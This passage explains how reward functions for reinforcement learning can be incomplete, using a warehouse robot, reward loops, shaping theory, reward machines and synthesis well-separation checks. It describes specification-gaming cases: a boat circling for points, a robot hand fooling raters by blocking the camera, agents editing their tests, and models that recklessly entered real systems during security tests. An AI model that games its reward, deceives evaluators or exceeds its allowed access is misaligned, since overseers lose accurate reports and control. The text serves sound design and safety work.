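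A new term also needs something to measure. The reward in *Learning Extrinsic Dexterity with Parameterized Manipulation Primitives* (2023) discourages a robot arm from handling objects roughly as it flips them. It uses the current contact force, a maximum safe force, the height of the arm's tip and two hand-set parameters. The warehouse designers could do something similar with a force sensor in the gripper. But force is only an indirect measure of damage, and a safe limit for books would be too high for wine glasses. Inspecting parcels at the belt would measure damage more directly. Customers' complaints could also indicate damage, but they would arrive long after the episode had ended.

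Reward terms that designers add to help the agent learn can also create new flaws. In the Lego task, one version of the agent would not stack the bricks because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving the stacking reward.

Designers can set a weight without guessing by expressing every term in money, as Knox and colleagues propose for driving. If the robot's +2 stood for two dollars of income per delivery, w would be the average cost of a broken parcel. Designers could defend such a figure for crockery, but they would find it much harder to set one for a frightened co-worker.

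### What software can check

Tests for bad input values are the easiest to automate. A program can feed a reward function infinities, not-a-number, empty lists and missing files, and flag every case that scores as well as a success. Such a test would have caught both GenProg exploits, but it would have caught the aircraft overflow only if a person had first supplied the minimum force, because zero is an ordinary number.

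Software can also find variables that never affect the reward by changing one at a time while holding the others fixed. For a detailed simulator, it might list hundreds, most of them harmless to leave out, and a person has to decide which ones matter.

To check for omitted outcomes, a designer can script a bad policy, such as a robot that throws parcels, and compare its return with the intended policy's. The comparison is automatic, but someone must first think of the bad behavior. The simulator must also represent the damage, because even a correctly weighted penalty for breakage will never apply if the simulated parcels cannot break.

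## Time limits, loops and state transitions

A reward function can assign a sensible value to every outcome and still favour the wrong policy, because the return also depends on how long an episode lasts and how many times the agent can collect each reward. Most of the timing, startup and shutdown questions on Jaffe and colleagues' checklist have counterparts for training tasks.

| Criterion for control software | Question about the training task | Answer for the warehouse robot |
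|---|---|---|
| Timeout for a missing input | What does the agent earn if it waits forever? | It loses 0.05 a second, or 30 by the end of the episode |
| Age limit on data | Can a reward arrive long after the action that earned it? | Not stated, because the specification gives no delay for the belt sensor |
| Maximum arrival rate | How often can the agent collect each reward, and how often would it do so when working as intended? | No limit, against once every 30 seconds |
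| Latency | Do penalties and discounting keep their meaning if the time step changes? | Yes, because the penalty is per second and there is no discounting |
| Startup | In which states do episodes begin, and can anything left over from the last one earn reward? | Not stated |
| Shutdown | What ends an episode, and can the agent gain by ending it early? | A collision ends it, and the agent sometimes gains |

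The state in which each episode starts is easy to overlook. Suppose the robot's battery lasts 20 minutes and every 10-minute episode begins with a full charge. The battery never runs out during training, so the robot has no reason to learn to recharge it. If a parcel from the previous episode is still in the light beam, the robot could also earn a reward of 2 before it moves.

Changing the step length causes the most trouble when the designers discount future rewards. Suppose they had set γ to 0.99 per step. With one-second steps, the reward of 2 for a parcel 30 seconds away is worth 2 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 1.48. If an engineer speeds the controller up to ten steps per second without changing γ, the same parcel is 300 steps away and its reward is worth about 0.10. To keep the original task, the engineer would have to raise γ to about 0.999.

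### Waiting forever and ending early

Control software needs timeouts for inputs that never come, and a training task may need one for an agent that never acts. Tom Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, presented a program that plays Nintendo games. It uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the console's memory that tend to rise, then tries button presses and picks those that increase the numbers. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, then paused the game just before the stack reached the top and left it paused. Losing would have made the numbers worse, while pausing kept them unchanged.

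Murphy's program searches for good moves instead of training a policy, but a trained agent with the same objective would have the same incentive to pause. A reviewer could have found the problem by asking what the program gains or loses in a state where nothing happens. A small penalty per second would eventually make pausing worse than losing, but removing the pause button would be simpler.

The warehouse robot is penalized for every second that passes, which creates the opposite problem. If it crashes in the first second, its return is about −5. If it works for the full 600 seconds and delivers n parcels, its return is 2n − 30. That is −6 for 12 parcels and −4 for 13, so a policy that lasts the full episode must deliver at least 13 parcels to do better than crashing at once.

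The intended policy, with a return of 10, still ranks well above crashing. But a robot at the start of training might deliver only two or three parcels, so training would push it towards collisions. Once it crashes in the first second of every episode, it gets no more experience of delivering parcels. Crashing at once also becomes the better policy if the warehouse moves its shelves so that each trip takes 50 seconds, because even a robot that works steadily then delivers only 12 parcels.

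The designers could raise the collision penalty above 30, the largest total time penalty for idling. Or they could delete the time penalty, which is not useful here because all policies that last the full 600 seconds lose the same 30, so it does not change how they rank, and the reward for parcels already favours speed. Without the time penalty, crashing at once returns −5, standing still returns 0 and the intended policy returns 40. Training might still settle on standing still, but that does not break the robot. Knox and colleagues similarly compare crashing with idling under published rewards for self-driving cars.

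An agent earns no reward after an episode ends, so ending early benefits an agent that would otherwise have lost reward and penalizes one that would have gained some. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) gives an example of the penalty. In its experiments, a human expert could end an episode by pressing an emergency stop while a policy was running. The policy learned to avoid interventions above all else, even when the reward meant to discourage them was always zero, and its success rate at the task collapsed. A reviewer who read only the reward formula would have found nothing about interventions in it.

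### A time limit the agent cannot observe

Most training uses time limits, and designers often treat them as a convenience rather than part of the task. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows why that can go wrong. In its simplest example, an agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and each further step there gives a reward of −1. The episode ends after T steps.

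With T = 10, jumping on the last step returns 1, and jumping on the first returns 1 − 9 = −8. The best policy is to wait nine steps and then jump. An agent that cannot observe the time cannot follow this policy, because state A looks the same on every step. Its best option is to stay in A and earn nothing. The time limit makes the remaining time part of the state, but the designer left it out of the agent's observations.

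The hidden limit also disrupts learning. Many training algorithms estimate the value of a state, which is the return the agent can expect from there on. If the same state can occur both just before the cut-off and long before it, the algorithm averages two very different values. Pardo and colleagues added the remaining time to the agent's input on 19 simulated control tasks and reported significantly better and more stable performance with PPO, a widely used training algorithm. The difference was clearest without discounting, where the standard version often diverged drastically.

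An agent that receives the remaining time as an input will use it. Pardo's group trained a simulated one-legged robot with this input, and it hopped forward, then dived just before the 300-step limit to gain a little extra distance. They call this a "photo finish". The dive is correct if the task really ends at step 300, but a robot that has to keep going will have fallen.

When a time limit exists only for training, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the cut-off as an interruption. The algorithm estimates the reward the agent would have received after the final state and adds it to the return, instead of counting future reward as zero. Agents trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

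*Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of training environments in which an episode can end by termination, because of the state the agent has reached, or by truncation, because time has run out. The library's predecessor, OpenAI Gym, did not clearly separate the two. The paper's example is a race with a fixed number of laps. If the finish counts as termination, the agent may cross the line at a speed that would make it crash moments later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish counts as truncation, the agent learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

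*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the separate treatment of time limits as standard practice for one large family of algorithms. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) instead extends the step limit until the discounted reward beyond it is too small to matter. If no step can earn more than 1 and γ is 0.99, about 459 extra steps bring the neglected reward below 1.

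*Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further and recommends treating the time limit as a setting that the learning system may adjust, because it strongly affects how often an untrained agent reaches the goal by chance. The recommendation applies to tasks where the agent has to reach a goal in minimum time and the task itself ends only at the goal. Changing the limit does not change such a task, so the recommendation is compatible with the view of Knox and colleagues that termination conditions are part of the problem. A reviewer therefore has to know how the training code handles the limit as well as how long it is.

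The warehouse specification ends an episode after "600 seconds, or until a collision", but does not state whether each ending is a termination or a truncation. If the robot will work all day, the time limit should be a truncation and the collision a termination. The designers would then also need a discount factor γ below 1 to keep the return finite.

### Loops that pay

Leveson's criteria for state machines require behaviour that should repeat to lie on a cycle. A reward designer also has to look for cycles that should not repeat. No cycle that the agent can reach and that people would call useless must have a positive total reward. Without discounting, a loop that takes k steps and gives a reward of c returns about cT/k over T steps, so in a long enough episode it will return more than a goal that is rewarded only once. Discounting limits the loop's return to c/(1 − γᵏ), where c is now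 the discounted reward for one round, but this limit can still be higher than the reward for finishing.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. If the goal is outside a circle of 20-metre radius, each lap takes the bicycle 40 metres closer to the goal, which earns reward, and then 40 metres away again, which carries no penalty.

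*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100. Each ordinary move earns −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal to encourage progress. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. An agent that can repeat this without limit will eventually collect more than the 100 at the goal.

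The CoastRunners reward fails the same test. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that the game gives points for hitting targets but doesn't directly reward progress along the course, so the boat earned more points each time it circled the lagoon. It kept circling while crashing, catching fire and going the wrong way, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). To find the loop before training, a reviewer would have needed to know that targets reappear and that the boat can turn round. Neither fact appears in the reward, but someone who had played the game for half an hour would probably have known both.

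Suppose the warehouse robot can lift a parcel off the belt and put it back through the light beam every 4 seconds. Each cycle earns 2 − 4 × 0.05 = 1.8. If a parcel is already on the belt when the episode starts, the robot can complete 150 cycles and earn 270, which is 27 times the return of the intended policy. If it has to fetch the first parcel, it still earns 256.

Asking about arrival rates would have pointed to this flaw, since a robot that needs 30 seconds per trip cannot deliver a parcel every 4 seconds. Capping the reward rate is a poor fix. With a cap of one reward every 20 seconds, the robot could still earn a return of 30 by cycling. A cap of one every 30 seconds would only give the useless policy the same return as the intended one.

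### Shaping rewards that cancel round a loop

Randløv and Alstrøm's bonus was a case of reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for partial progress so that the agent learns faster. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. The shaping reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

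F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F to any reward function R leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the environment's dynamics.

The reason is easiest to see without discounting. Suppose an agent goes from A to B to C and back to A. The shaping rewards add up to

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the loop's total reward doesn't change. In Klassen's row of positions, the potential rises by 3 with each position towards the goal. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4, for a total of −2, as in the original problem.

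With discounting, the terms round a single loop need not add up to zero, but over a whole episode almost everything still cancels. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the shaped return G′ of an episode that ends in state s_T after T steps as

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return without shaping. The agent cannot influence the starting state s₀. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the final state shrinks to nothing as the episode gets longer.

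In short episodes that term can matter. Suppose the warehouse designers set Φ to 1 while the robot holds a parcel and 0 otherwise. Over a normal delivery, the robot gains 1 at the shelf and loses it at the belt. If the episode ends while the robot is holding a parcel, it keeps the 1, so it would gain by picking up any parcel within reach in the last few seconds. Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode removes this incentive.

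Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, potential differences are the only additions guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Jenner and colleagues show that this still holds when certain transitions are known to be impossible, as long as the agent might be able to choose among the ones that remain.

Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its initial value estimates. The potential works as an initial guess, which experience then corrects.

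*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler bonuses that lack the guarantee of potential-based rewards. With these bonuses, someone has to look for loops by hand or with a program that searches a model of the task.

The same cancellation repairs the warehouse loop. If the robot loses 2 for each parcel it takes off the belt, a cycle yields 2 − 2 − 0.2 = −0.2. A whole episode of cycling then returns −30, the same as standing still. The theorem does not justify this repair, because it guarantees only that the optimal policy stays the same, and here the optimal policy was the problem. The repair also depends on a sensor that detects removals. If the robot can take a parcel off downstream of the sensor and carry it round to the front, each cycle again adds 2 without the deduction. The robot must also not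 lose reward when a packer takes a parcel off to fix its label.

### Dead ends and irreversible steps

Leveson's path criteria also require every hazardous state to have a way back to a safe one. A training task needs the same check because an agent can earn a reward on the way into a state it cannot leave.

*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) gives an example with nine connected rooms, in which the agent has to reach a middle region and then a goal. The middle region contains a trap, which is easy to miss because the rest of the region has a path to the goal. An agent that enters the trap has completed the first stage but cannot recover to complete the second.

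The program AutoSpec looks for stages at which a trained agent succeeds too rarely. It samples attempts and tries several changes, such as removing starting points from which the agent failed. AutoSpec needs at least one round of training, but a designer with a map of the environment could look for traps earlier by working backwards from the goal and marking every state that has a path to it. Any unmarked state in the middle region is a trap. AutoSpec only narrows a specification, so every attempt that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one. The method assumes that the old version described the intended task.

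The warehouse specification has no rule for a robot that wedges itself between two shelves without setting off the collision sensor. The robot loses 0.05 reward per second until the time limit, and in a real warehouse someone would have to pull it out. The designers could end the episode when the robot gets stuck, but they would need to add a penalty. Otherwise, as with crashes, getting stuck in the first few seconds would return about 0 and score higher than every full-length policy that delivers 14 parcels or fewer.

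An irreversible step can be the purpose of the task, as when the conveyor carries each delivered parcel away for good. A program that lists every one-way transition in a model would include both deliveries and broken crockery, and a person would have to sort them.

### Reward machines

Most reward functions are formulas or code, in which cycles and dead ends are hard to see. They are easier to see in a reward machine, a finite-state machine that gives rewards on its transitions and is much like the requirements state machine that Leveson's group used. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) defines a reward machine by a set of states with a starting state and final states, a set of events, a rule that gives the next state for each state and event, a reward rule, and a labelling function that identifies which event has just happened in the environment.

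The robot's original reward corresponds to a machine with a single state, which gives a reward of 2 whenever a parcel reaches the belt. A better machine uses its state to record where the parcel came from. Each cell below gives the next state and the reward, omitting collisions and the time penalty.

| Robot's state | Takes parcel from shelf | Takes parcel from belt | Puts parcel on belt | Puts parcel anywhere else |
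|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty-handed | Carrying new parcel, 0 | Carrying old parcel, 0 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Carrying new parcel | Impossible | Impossible | Empty-handed, +2 | |
| Carrying old parcel | Impossible | Impossible | Empty-handed, 0 | |

A reviewer can see the loops in this table. Taking a parcel from a shelf and putting it on the belt earns a reward of 2, as it should, while taking one from the belt and putting it back earns 0. The two blank cells are missing transitions of the kind the robustness criteria catch, and a designer in a hurry might fill both with "Empty-handed, 0".

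That would open a new loop. The robot could take a parcel off the belt, set it on a nearby shelf, pick it up again as a "new" parcel and deliver it for a reward of 2. If this takes 8 seconds, each round yields 1.6 and a whole episode yields 120. A reader can find the loop by tracing the states in the table, but only because the table has a column for putting parcels down in other places. A safer design would read each parcel's barcode and reward its delivery only once.

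Experts usually write reward machines by hand, which takes time. Creus Castanver and colleagues had a language model write them from a description of the task, with a second model criticising the drafts and a person optionally approving the result. On three long puzzles in a grid world, an agent trained with these machines reached nearly perfect reward, while the comparison agents made no progress. The researchers also found the machines easy to read and modify. But the experiments tested how well agents learn, and a reward machine can help an agent learn an incorrectly specified task. A reviewer also has to check the labelling function, because a correct table doesn't help if the code outputs "puts parcel on belt" when the parcel has fallen beside it.

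Ordinary reward machines have no clock, so they cannot express a deadline directly. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks, so a designer can write timing rules into the transitions. In one of its tests, on a simulated taxi with 500 states, the machine had only 6 states. Combining the taxi states, machine states and possible clock readings gave 1,402,500 states, of which the agent visited 3,148 while learning. A person could check the machine's 6 states in an afternoon, but would need software to check the combined states.

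### Tasks that no reward on single steps can express

The barcode repair needs memory, because the reward depends on which parcels the robot has delivered before. An ordinary reward function takes only the current state, the action and the next state as input. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved that there are tasks that no such function can express.

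"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, as an ordering of policies from better to worse, or as an ordering of the paths an agent might take. For each, it shows that some tasks in some environments can't be expressed by rewarding single steps. For example, an agent on a grid might have to always move in the same direction, where any of the four directions will do. If the state records only the agent's position, no reward function ranks those four policies above all others.

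Suppose an agent visits two states equally often whatever it does, and has two actions in each. The task is to use a different action in each state. Let x₁ and x₂ be the values of the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ their values in the second. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, and the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Each pair's earnings add up to x₁ + x₂ + y₁ + y₂, so no choice of values makes both acceptable policies earn more than both unacceptable ones.

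Such tasks also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each condition, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every condition, some sets had no reward function that expressed them. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

Designers can often work around the theorem. Suppose the warehouse's managers don't mind whether the robot circulates clockwise or anticlockwise, as long as it always goes the same way, so that packers can predict where it will come from. No reward based only on position and movement fully expresses that preference. But the managers need only one good policy, so the designers can pick clockwise and reward it. They could also add the robot's first choice of direction to the state, which is the sort of memory that a reward machine supplies.

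Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward function exists and constructs one if it does. It compares each acceptable policy with the policies that differ from it by a single action, and solves a set of linear inequalities that require the acceptable policies to receive more reward. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem. But the designer has to supply the full list of acceptable policies and an exact, finite model of the environment, and producing those is already most of the work of specifying the task.

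The model must also represent the right environment. Abel and colleagues proved that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single function that works in both.

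## Environment assumptions the agent can break

The warehouse robot earns a reward of 2 whenever something interrupts the light beam on the belt. The designers assumed that parcels would do this, but an empty gripper can too. If the robot stands at the belt and passes its gripper through the beam once a second for 600 seconds, it earns 1,200 and loses 30 to the time penalty, for a return of 1,170, compared with 10 for the intended policy.

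Some of the repairs for the parcel loop don't help here. A deduction for removing parcels from the belt never applies, because the robot doesn't remove any. In the reward machine, the cell for an empty-handed robot putting a parcel on the belt is marked "Impossible". If the code detects that event with the light beam, the gripper can trigger it, and the reward then depends on how the programmer handled a case nobody expected. Reading barcodes does work, because the gripper doesn't have one.

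The designers assumed that only a new parcel would interrupt the beam. The robot can break this assumption by interrupting the beam without a new parcel, and it gets more reward when it does.

### The four-variable model

Software engineers have a standard way to separate assumptions about the world from requirements. *Functional documents for computer systems* (Parnas and Madey, 1995) describes a control system by four groups of variables and the relations between them.

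| Part of the model | Meaning | Warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored quantities (m) | What users want the system to measure | Whether a new parcel has reached the belt |
| Inputs (i) | Values in the computer's input registers | The light-beam reading |
| Outputs (o) | Values in the computer's output registers | Motor commands |
| Controlled quantities (c) | What users want the system to control | Positions of the parcels and the gripper |
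| NAT | Combinations of m and c that nature and existing equipment allow | Parcels do not reach the belt unless something carries them there |
| REQ | Combinations of m and c that users accept | Parcels reach the belt quickly and without collisions |
| IN | Inputs that are possible for given values of m | The beam breaks when a new parcel arrives and at no other time |
| OUT | Values of c that are possible for given outputs | The gripper moves as the motor commands direct |

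The relation SOF describes what the software does with its inputs. The software is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables,

IN(m, i) ∧ SOF(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ∧ NAT(m, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c)

Each variable stands for a history over time, so the formula covers whole runs of the system. Parnas and Madey point out that if IN, OUT or NAT is false, any software behaviour counts as acceptable. They consider this reasonable because a false IN or OUT means a device has broken, and nobody can expect software to meet its requirements then.

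In conventional control software, a programmer writes SOF and has no reason to want a broken sensor. Training instead selects whichever policy earns the highest return, and the reward is computed from the inputs rather than from the monitored and controlled quantities the designers care about. A policy can therefore earn a high return either by satisfying REQ or by making IN false. The robot earns 117 times as much by making IN false as by satisfying REQ.

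A system often can't measure the quantity users care about, so it measures something related. Parnas and Madey recommend writing the requirements in terms of the quantity of interest anyway. The warehouse designers instead specified +2 when the "light-beam sensor on the belt reports a parcel", and never mentioned parcels arriving. If they had written "+2 for each new parcel that reaches the belt" and, on a separate line, "detected by the light beam", a reviewer could have compared the two statements.

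The designers' belief can't count as domain knowledge in Zave and Jackson's sense either, because the robot can make it false by moving its arm, even if it was true when someone checked it. Reviewers who follow a standard checklist may still miss the problem, since the one from Lutz and colleagues does not directly address NAT.

### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumptions

Researchers have studied a formal version of this problem in reactive synthesis, where a program automatically builds a controller from a logical specification. The specification typically has the form "if assumptions A hold, guarantee G", and the controller is guaranteed to satisfy only that formula. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise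 by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Bloem and colleagues assign a payoff to each combination of outcomes:

| | Assumptions broken | Assumptions hold |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee not met | 1 | 0 |
| Guarantee met | 1 | 1 |

The formula rules out only the outcome worth 0. A controller that wins the match and one that injures the player both satisfy it, so a synthesis program may return the second because it is simpler.

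One example is a system that receives requests and issues grants. The environment is assumed to make infinitely many requests and never to repeat a request before the system has granted it. The system has to grant each request at the next step. If the system never grants anything, then after the first request the environment can either ask again, which breaks the second assumption, or stay silent forever, which breaks the first. Either way, one assumption is false, so the system meets its specification without granting any requests.

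GR(1) synthesis, a widely used method, closes part of this loophole. It requires the system to keep its safety guarantees, which are conditions on every step, for as long as the environment has kept its own safety assumptions. The trick then fails, because withholding a grant violates the guarantee before the environment has violated any assumption. But the trick still works if the guarantee is only that a grant comes eventually, because no particular step violates that guarantee.

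Raising both payoffs in the bottom row to 2, as Bloem and colleagues describe, also helps. A coach who can win then prefers winning, but a coach who is about to lose still gains by injuring a player, since 1 is more than 0. Removing that incentive would require a payoff below 0 for breaking the assumption, which would also punish coaches whose players get hurt by accident.

### The well-separation check

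A specification is well separated if the system cannot force the environment to violate the environment assumptions from any reachable state. Klein and Pnueli studied specifications that lack this property in GR(1) synthesis, and *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Ringert, 2016) presents tools to detect them and find the causes.

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) describes how to check whether a specification is well separated. The check keeps the assumptions, removes every restriction on the system and replaces the guarantee with False, a condition that nothing can satisfy. The new specification, "if the assumptions hold, then False", is true only when an assumption fails, so a controller can win only by breaking one. If the synthesis program finds a winning strategy from any reachable state, the original specification is not well separated.

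The user guide for Spectra, a specification language from Tel Aviv University, has a small example about a forklift. Two of its assumptions are:

1. The forklift is always at a station again eventually.
2. If the motor is stopped, the station sensor gives the same reading at the next step.

Two assumptions that look harmless can let a forklift avoid its task of repeatedly delivering cargo. The first is that the forklift can always find a station. The second is that stations do not move, so the station sensor's reading stays the same while the motor is off. The forklift can drive away from a station until the sensor reads "no station", then stop and never start again. Because it never reaches another station, the first assumption is false, and the forklift no longer has to deliver anything.

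One repair is to weaken the first assumption to "the forklift is always eventually at a station or stopped". Parking then no longer violates the assumption, so the forklift has to deliver. But the guide's example has three more assumptions, and two of them allow a faster exploit. One says that the cargo sensor detects something at the step after the forklift drops cargo, and the other says that backing up clears the sensor. If the forklift drops its cargo while backing up, the sensor would have to be on and off at once, so no environment can satisfy both assumptions.

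Maoz and Ringert tested 79 specifications and found that non-well-separation was "a common problem". Their tools also find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that together cause the flaw. For the forklift, the guide highlights the two assumptions about stations.

Engineers who don't run the check tend to discover the flaw late. Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023), in *Using Reactive Synthesis*, followed 20 students who worked in pairs for a semester and wrote 88 specifications for robots and traffic lights. Six teams reported problems with well-separation, and in many cases they noticed only after watching the controller run for a while. One team had assumed that a robot's engine fault would clear when the robot reached its starting point. But the environment's values are set before the robot moves at each step, so the fault could not clear in time. Having the fault clear one step later fixed the specification.

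All the participants found bugs in specifications that had passed the check. One team had mistakenly written part of a "freeze mode" as assumptions about the environment instead of guarantees about the system, and the specification still passed. The warehouse designers made the same mistake if they assumed the robot would keep its gripper out of the beam.

The check also covers only what the model represents. Maoz and Ringert (2019), in *Spectra*, describe a Lego forklift whose lifting mechanism was destroyed when the controller commanded it to lift cargo it had already lifted. Their specification assumes that the lift motor eventually acknowledges every command, and a broken lift presumably can't. In the model, lifting twice does no damage, so no analysis of the specification could have found this way of breaking the assumption. After the robot broke, they added a guarantee against lifting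 twice.

Conner and colleagues examine the finished strategy as well as the specification. They build supervisors, programs that choose a robot's next action when the last one succeeds or fails. Some strategies met their specifications but entered cycles from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software does not build a controller when it finds such a cycle, but it only reports a lack of well-separation, which means that the robot can force the environment to break the specification's assumptions. A reward designer has to wait until after training to check for these cycles, because there is no finished strategy to examine before then.

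### Reviewing a reward for breakable assumptions

For each input to the reward function, a reviewer can write down the assumptions under which it matches the quantity people care about, then check whether any action available to the agent could make one of them false. The check has to include actions that no sensible policy would take. If the agent can break an assumption, the designers can remove the action that breaks it, monitor the assumption, or penalize violations.

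| Assumption | How the robot could break it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Only new parcels interrupt the beam | Wave the gripper through it, or put an old parcel back | Move the beam behind a fence (removes the action) |
| The collision sensor registers every impact | Hit things with a part of the arm that the sensor does not cover | Add a second sensor and compare the two (monitors the assumption) |
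| The belt carries parcels away | Pile up parcels until the belt jams | Measure the belt's speed (monitors the assumption) |
| The robot, not a packer, delivers the parcels that earn reward | Leave parcels where packers will pick them up and put them on the belt | Charge for each parcel left on the floor (prices the violation) |
| The clock runs at the right speed | No action affects it | None needed |

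Removing the action is usually the safest repair because it does not depend on detecting anything. If the designers put the beam two metres down the belt, behind a fence, the robot can't wave at it or take back parcels that have passed it. At a belt speed of half a metre per second, rewards arrive 4 seconds later, and parcels that the robot delivers in the last 4 seconds earn nothing. The fence also adds an assumption, that only parcels travel on the belt. A robot that can reach a pile of empty boxes might send those through, so the reviewer has to check whether the agent can break the new assumption too.

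Monitoring needs a second measurement that the robot can't falsify with the same action. A scale under the belt would show that nothing heavy had arrived when the gripper broke the beam. The designers also have to decide what should happen when the two measurements disagree. Parnas and Madey suggest writing separate, weaker requirements for when a device is broken. Without them, the specification may allow the system to do anything in that case. Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system that must work if fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 arrive, a controller that meets this specification may stop serving planes altogether. For the robot, a reasonable rule would be to withhold the reward of 2 whenever the beam and the scale disagree, and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

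Choosing a penalty for false interruptions is harder. If the scale caught every one, any penalty above 2 would remove the incentive to wave. If it catches only one in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20. If the scale also raises a false alarm on 2 per cent of real deliveries, a penalty of 20 reduces the average return of the intended policy, which makes 20 deliveries per episode, from 10 to 2. These figures assume that the scale catches the same share of false interruptions throughout training, but the robot may learn to press on the belt as it waves. If the scale never catches that, no penalty is large enough to deter it.

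Designers with a simulator can also adapt the synthesis check's method of replacing the guarantee with False. They would train a throwaway agent that earns reward only for interrupting the beam when no new parcel has arrived, which the simulator can determine directly. If the agent succeeds, the assumption is breakable, and the way it succeeded shows which action to remove. Failure would be weaker evidence than a synthesis check that finds no strategy, because the check considers every strategy in its model, while a training run tries only some.

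*Kind Controllers and Fast Heuristics for Non-Well-Separated GR(1) Specifications* (Gorenstein, Maoz and Ringert, 2024) shows how to synthesize controllers that never prevent the environment from meeting its assumptions, even when the specification would allow it. Ordinary reward training does not guarantee this, so reward designers have to find the breakable assumptions themselves.

### Cameras, simulators and real networks

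People who score an agent's attempts also rely on inputs, such as camera images. In one OpenAI experiment, which Krakovna and colleagues include in their collection of specification gaming examples, human raters watched a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp it. The raters saw a flat image, so they could judge the hand's real position only if they could tell how far away it was. OpenAI's researchers added thick lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. A reviewer could have found the problem earlier by asking how the hand might look successful from that one camera without touching anything.

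Designers tend to assume real physics as NAT without writing it down, but an agent in a simulator is constrained only by the physics that the programmers implemented. Krakovna's group describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. The anthology of digital evolution describes simulated swimming creatures whose twitching accumulated errors in the physics calculation and moved them at unrealistic speeds. A walking robot has to move its legs, so designers can't prevent such exploits by removing that action. They can instead monitor quantities that real physics would conserve or limit, such as energy and top speed, and withhold reward when the simulation breaks those limits.

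Software agents can break assumptions more directly, for instance by editing the tests that score them.

An assumption can also be false before the agent does anything. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

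These were evaluations rather than training runs, and the testers wrongly assumed that the test environment was isolated. The models did not break the isolation to raise a score. It had already failed, so asking which actions could break it would have missed the fault. The reviewer has to test whether an assumption like this one is true in the actual set-up. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment, before any model ran, would probably have revealed the connection.

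## Checks applied to published reward functions

Knox and colleagues came closest to a completeness review of real reward functions. They wrote eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 papers that used reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For ten of these, they reconstructed the whole task specification, usually by writing to the researchers who had designed it. Only the check for learnable loopholes relies on watching a trained agent. The others need the reward formula, some arithmetic, or an account of how the designers arrived at the reward.

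| Check | Failure counts as | Nearest completeness family | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | Problem | Loops and paths | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Mismatch with people's preferences | Problem | None | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| Undesired risk tolerance | Problem | None | All 9 tolerate more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
| Learnable loopholes | Problem | Loops and paths | One mild case |
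| Missing attributes | Problem | Omitted outcomes | All 10 rewards lack at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Warning | None | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Warning | None | All 8 teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description | Warning | Time steps and end conditions | 9 of 10 papers |

In their 2021 preprint, Knox and colleagues had counted missing attributes as a warning too, which made four problems and four warnings.

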